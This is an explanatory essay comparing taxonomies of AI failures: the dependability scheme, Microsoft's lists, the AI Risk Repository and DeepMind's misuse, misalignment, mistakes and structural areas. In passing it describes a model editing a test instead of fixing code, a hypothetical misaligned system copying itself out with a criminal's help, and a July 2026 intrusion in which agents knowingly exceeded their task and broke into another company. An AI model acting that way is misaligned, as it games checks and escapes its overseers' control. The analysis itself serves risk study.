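Microsoft's *Complete AI threat modeling*, a guide for developers, is closer to the 2019 division between intentional and unintentional failures. It mentions overreliance as a risk but tells teams to map misuse "based on adversarial intent". For applications that handle sensitive data, it recommends separating outside inputs from system instructions and refers developers to the November 2019 threat-modelling guide. That guide advises on validating inputs but predates prompt injection and doesn't cover system prompts.

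## Would another way of sorting failures do better?

Fifteen years before Microsoft's first list, *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) combined attacks and accidents in one scheme, in which intent was only one feature among several. The paper brought together two fields. Dependability engineers, who try to build systems that people can justifiably trust, had begun with accidents and realised that these were only part of the problem. Security specialists had concentrated on confidentiality and later gave more attention to integrity and availability.

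### Faults, errors and failures

The scheme separates a failure from its causes. A *failure* is an event in which a system's service departs from what it should be. An *error* is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a *fault* is the cause of an error, or what investigators judge to be the cause.

Suppose a developer trains the sign classifier of a driverless car without any photographs of fog. This gap is a fault, but it stays dormant while the weather is clear. Then, in fog, the classifier labels a stop sign as a speed-limit sign. The classifier has failed, and its wrong label becomes an error in the software that plans the car's route. If the car then drives through the junction without stopping, the whole system has failed. If the planning software checks the label against a map that shows the stop sign, the car may still stop.

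The fog is a fault too, but an external one, and it does harm only because of the gap inside the system. Avižienis and colleagues call such a gap a vulnerability, and they compare an intrusion attempt to physical interference getting into a machine that lacks shielding. If, on a clear day, somebody puts a misleading sticker on the sign, the external fault is malicious and the vulnerability may be different. But the wrong label, the planner's error and the crash are the same, and an engineer can add the map check without knowing anyone's intent.

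In these terms, many of the 2019 "failure modes" are faults. A backdoor is a malicious fault that lies dormant until the trigger appears, and incomplete testing is one reason faults stay in a product. A stolen model, however, is a failure of confidentiality.

The scheme also better explains the phrase "formally correct but completely unsafe". Avižienis and colleagues judge a failure by what the system is for, not by the written specification. A robot that delivers its box and breaks a vase has done what its designer specified, so the fault is in the specification.

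They also distinguish a single wrong answer from an undependable system, which fails more often or more severely than is acceptable. An error rate of 1% may be acceptable for holiday pictures but not for X-rays. The 2019 entry on natural adversarial examples has no such threshold, so even one error found by searching for it counts as a failure.

### Deliberate but not malicious

Avižienis and colleagues classify faults from eight viewpoints with two values each. A fault can arise in development or in use, inside or outside the system, from nature or from people, and in hardware or software. It can be permanent or temporary. The other three viewpoints are whether the people involved meant harm, whether they acted deliberately, and whether they made an honest slip or lacked the competence for the job. This would allow 256 combinations, but many make no sense, because a natural event such as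 lightning can't have an objective. They identify 31 likely combinations.

The 2019 taxonomy's biggest gap is that it doesn't separate malice from deliberate action. A deliberate fault without malice is a bad decision, usually made to save money, keep a system fast or make it easier to use. People often recognise it as a fault only after something has gone wrong.

A developer who knows that her language model may repeat private training text might skip the test for it because the release is due. The 2019 taxonomy treats her no differently from a developer who has never heard of the problem, because neither is an adversary. A commenter on Schneier's blog called a bridge's failure "intentional" because its builder had knowingly saved money on it, and that failure belongs in the same class as the skipped test.

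The viewpoint on competence would interest lawyers because it distinguishes simple bad luck from mistakes made by someone unqualified for her job or by an organisation that took on work beyond its abilities. Avižienis and colleagues think that recognising such a mistake may take a board of inquiry or a court.

The scheme does not divide malicious faults by intent or competence, so it puts a protester who defeats a police camera in the same class as a shoplifter who defeats a shop's camera, as Microsoft's taxonomy does. It also requires investigators to establish more about people's states of mind, which is feasible in an inquiry with access to staff and records. But its 31 classes are too many for someone who has to sort bug reports in an afternoon.

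The taxonomy is most useful during design, when engineers decide which faults a system must withstand. If a car's camera breaks, an identical backup camera and classifier will help. But the backup classifier will have the same gaps in its training as the first, so engineers need a separately designed classifier to guard against those. Even that may not stop an attacker, because an image that misleads one model often misleads another. Engineers therefore have to consider the cause of a failure when choosing a defence, even if different causes lead to the same behaviour on the road.

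### Who caused it, why and when

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), a database that researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland maintain, sorts risks in two ways. The first taxonomy records whether a human or an AI system causes a risk, whether the outcome is intentional, and whether it arises before or after release. The second sorts the same risks by the kind of harm, such as discrimination or misinformation. The researchers found that lists of causes and lists of harms did not fit into each other, which may explain some of the untidiness of the 2019 list.

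The March 2026 version contains 1,725 risks from 74 published documents. It is a survey of what people have written about AI risks, so it cannot show how often they occur. The researchers could sort 1,480 of the risks by cause. They classed 35% of these as intentional, 35% as unintentional and 30% as "other", where the original document did not make the intent clear.

Adding up the published combinations gives a rough idea of how much a two-way split misses. The two combinations closest to the halves of the 2019 taxonomy are intentional human acts, at about 23% of the sorted risks, and unintended outcomes of AI systems, at about 20%. Together they cover less than half. Another 9% or so are unintended results of human decisions, and at least 8% are risks that an AI system causes intentionally. The 23% also overstates the match with the taxonomy's intentional half, because it includes people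 who use AI to harm others as well as people who attack AI systems.

Slattery and colleagues also use "intentional" more broadly than the 2019 taxonomy does. They apply it to an expected outcome of pursuing some goal, whether or not anyone is an adversary. If a company expects its product to treat some customers unfairly and sells it anyway, the unfair treatment would count as intentional.

Only some of the risks in the 30% would stay unclear however fully they were described. The coders followed each document's wording and did not guess at intent, so the category includes risks that a document described vaguely and that more detail could clarify. It also includes risks that can arise either intentionally or by accident, such as an AI system that infringes people's privacy through the data it collects or the conclusions it draws. The researchers do not report how many risks are of each kind.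 Still, 67 of the 74 documents contain at least one risk of unclear intent, and a scheme with only intentional and unintentional categories would have forced the coders to guess for more than 400 risks.

### Sorting by remedy

Google DeepMind's scheme starts from what a developer can do about a problem. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) plan for harms severe enough to damage humanity, but they intend their four areas to apply to AI in general:

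- In *misuse*, a user deliberately gets an AI system to cause harm against its developer's wishes. The developer restricts access to dangerous abilities and watches for attempts to reach them.
- In *misalignment*, the AI system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. The developer tries to train it better and, in case that fails, limits and monitors it as a company would an untrusted employee.
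- In *mistakes*, the system does not know that its actions will cause harm. An agent that runs a power grid might overload a line because it is unaware that the line needs maintenance. Ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and gradual release, is the remedy.
- *Structural risks* come from the way many people, organisations or AI systems interact, so that correcting any one of them would not have prevented the harm. These usually call for new norms or institutions.

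The biggest departure from Microsoft's 2019 taxonomy is that the AI system itself can be the adversary. Whether it counts as one depends on what it means for a system to know something, and Shah and colleagues use "know" very broadly. They include a bias the model has learned as a kind of instinct, and harm it makes no attempt to hide.

This leaves it unclear whether a simple system's failure counts as a mistake. A language model that edits a test instead of fixing the program may well have information about what its developer wanted. That is much harder to say of the simulated boat that moved back and forth over one arrow, although both are reward hacking.

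Shah and colleagues exclude mistakes and structural risks from their plan. They expect severe harm from mistakes to be much less likely, because ordinary safety practices have already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely rare. They admit this is partly because they set such a high threshold for severe harm. A hospital with an unreliable classifier could not exclude mistakes for the same reason.

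They also write that the areas are "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive". For example, a misaligned system might get a criminal to help it copy itself out of the company, and the developer would then need protections against both misalignment and misuse. The overlap does no harm when a developer is choosing protections, but the areas would be a poor basis for counting incidents.

### Five cases under four schemes

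The table applies the schemes to five cases. Siva Kumar and colleagues list Tay under poisoning. The other classifications follow from the definitions, and some are debatable.

| Case | 2019 taxonomy | Microsoft's 2025 pillars | Dependability scheme | DeepMind's areas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered stop sign | Attack (entry 7) | Security, on a loose reading of integrity | Malicious external fault that exploits a vulnerability | Mistake, though a person provoked it |
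| Fogged stop sign | Accident (entry 16) | Safety | Natural external fault that exposes a vulnerability | Mistake |
| Tay | Attack (entry 2) | Security and safety | Malicious messages, and a deliberate but nonmalicious design decision | Misuse |
| Training text leaked to an innocent user | No good match | Security | Nonmalicious development fault that an ordinary query activates | Mistake |
| July 2026 intrusion | Accident (entry 12) | Security, with some stretching | Development faults at OpenAI, and an intrusion at Hugging Face | Misalignment |

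DeepMind's definitions count both misread stop signs as mistakes, because the car does not know it has misread them. Misuse is a poor fit because the person with the sticker is not a user of the car's software and gives it no instructions. But the usual remedies for mistakes assume there is no adversary.

Microsoft's 2025 pillars don't separate the stickered sign from the foggy one on their own. They sort failures by the kind of harm, and both misreadings put the same car in the same junction. If misreading the stickered sign is a loss of integrity, so is misreading the foggy one. The 2019 taxonomy separates the two cleanly, and these are the cases that its split between intentional and unintentional failures handles best.

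For **Tay**, the schemes differ in how many causes they record. The 2019 taxonomy and DeepMind's areas both identify the hostile users as the cause. The dependability scheme adds Microsoft's decision to let a chatbot learn from strangers in public, a deliberate but not malicious choice. The 2025 pillars sort failures by effect, so Tay counts as a security failure because users corrupted what it had learned, and as a safety failure because people were exposed to the result.

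The 2019 taxonomy has no entry for private text that an innocent user receives by accident. Microsoft's newer label for such a leak, "security", is compatible with DeepMind's label, "mistake", because "security" describes what the owner of the text lost and "mistake" describes how the loss happened. Under the dependability scheme, the fault is deliberate if the developer knew about the problem and released the model anyway.

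DeepMind's definition of misalignment fits the intrusion much better than the 2019 taxonomy's accidents do, because the agents often recognised that they were going beyond their task. The intrusion seems less like a structural risk, even though more than a thousand agents took part in the exchanges that led to it. One company ran all of them, and better training or a tighter sandbox there would probably have prevented the break-in.

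The dependability scheme accounts for the victim best. It treats one system's failure as an external fault for the next, so it gives OpenAI and Hugging Face separate chains of causes. Avižienis and colleagues define intruders as malicious "humans and other systems", but by "systems" they meant malicious software such as viruses. Their 2004 scheme classes every malicious fault as human-made and has no class for software that chooses a target nobody gave it.

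Most of these disagreements come from putting different facts into a single label. An incident form could have separate fields for the weakness, what set it off, what was lost and whether anyone meant harm. Staff could leave the last field blank until they knew.

### Separate teams or one?

Some researchers think that the old division should be sharper. In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) define safety as the avoidance of unintended harm and security as resilience against intentional attacks. They object to the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* including malicious use under "safety", because they think this makes it harder to match a remedy to a risk.

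Their best argument comes from sending messages. Suppose Alice sends Bob the number 140 with a simple check, the last digit of the sum of its digits, which is 5. If noise on the line turns the number into 148, Bob calculates 3 and knows that something is wrong. But Eve, an attacker, can change the number to 940 and the check to 3, and Bob will notice nothing. Real checksums are more elaborate but have the same weakness. To stop Eve, Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key, which Eve cannot calculate.

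The example shows that a good defence against accidents can be worthless against an attacker. It is less convincing as an argument for two disciplines, because the code with the secret key would also detect noise, so Bob could use it for both. A better example for Lin and colleagues' argument comes from machine learning, where training an image classifier against attacks made it worse at classifying foggy images. A developer therefore does need two sets of tests.

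The case for handling safety and security together is that work on one can undo work on the other. Lin and colleagues report one version of this argument from *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024), in which security is often a precondition for safety because an attacker can disable a safety measure. For example, a filter that keeps a chatbot from giving dangerous instructions fails against anyone who knows a prompt that gets past it.

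In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) go further and argue that many current techniques for aligning AI with human goals plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. An AI system that reliably does what its user wants is more useful to a user who wants to do harm. They think alignment without this drawback is possible in principle. They are writing about future AI with general intelligence, so the argument matters less for an X-ray classifier, but it is a good reason for an alignment team to consider who will use the system.

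The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Lin and colleagues also want one framework for managing risk, with joint incident response and teams that include both safety and security experts. *Building Trust* (2024) recommends "distinct yet parallel structures" for safety and security within a single risk management function.

That arrangement would let a developer compare the results of both kinds of test, but it doesn't settle who handles an alert first. Before the July intrusion, OpenAI's responders treated a takeover by its agents as an ordinary break-in. Two teams could make the same mistake unless both see an alert before anyone classifies it.

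### Do people agree on intent?

A scheme that sorts failures by intent is reliable only if different people classify the same case the same way. There seems to be no published test of this for AI incidents. Slattery and colleagues had one reviewer code each risk, with discussion where necessary, and have not tested whether outsiders would classify new risks consistently.

The nearest evidence concerns other features. For *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024), a taxonomy of AI security incidents, three of its authors independently tagged five incidents. Because they could choose different numbers of tags, the paper measures how much their choices overlapped, with 1 meaning identical sets. The average was 0.71. They disagreed most over types of harm, an area where two of the three had much less background. Overlap with ChatGPT was lower, at about 0.55. Five incidents is a very small sample,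 and people who hadn't helped write the taxonomy would probably agree less.

Engineers did much better when they sorted by technical cause. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) covers 156 breakdowns in services that run AI models, which engineers assigned to four causes, such as infrastructure failures and wrong model settings. They used a written rulebook that two raters had tested and revised beforehand. When the researchers had 31 incidents labelled again, agreement was 0.89, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Because the sample was small, the true figure could be as low as 0.75.

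The engineers had a tested rulebook and technical incidents to work with, and nobody has given annotators the same help with intent, so we can't conclude that intent is harder to agree on than cause. Still, there is reason to expect it to be, at least in public records. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), the AI Incident Database and the OECD's incident monitor take their cases from news articles. A reporter may not know whether a chatbot's abusive reply followed a coordinated campaign or an innocent question.

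A case can enter either database without a finding about intent. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) quotes their definitions, which concern harm or near harm involving an AI system. An annotator who wants to add intent has to infer it from the same articles.

People who work with these records have described the difficulty but not measured it. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), a review of more than 750 incidents, concludes that some uncertainty about causes and technical details is unavoidable. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) warns that people classify incidents and harms differently depending on their experience, and it recommends regular audits of the databases.

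Companies have better evidence than newspapers do, including logs and, for some agents, written reasoning. A 2025 draft of the EU's code of practice for large AI models would commit developers to report the chain of events behind a serious incident, as far as they can reconstruct it, and to analyze its root cause. Such reports would give annotators more evidence, but the companies writing them may prefer to describe a bad decision as an attack.
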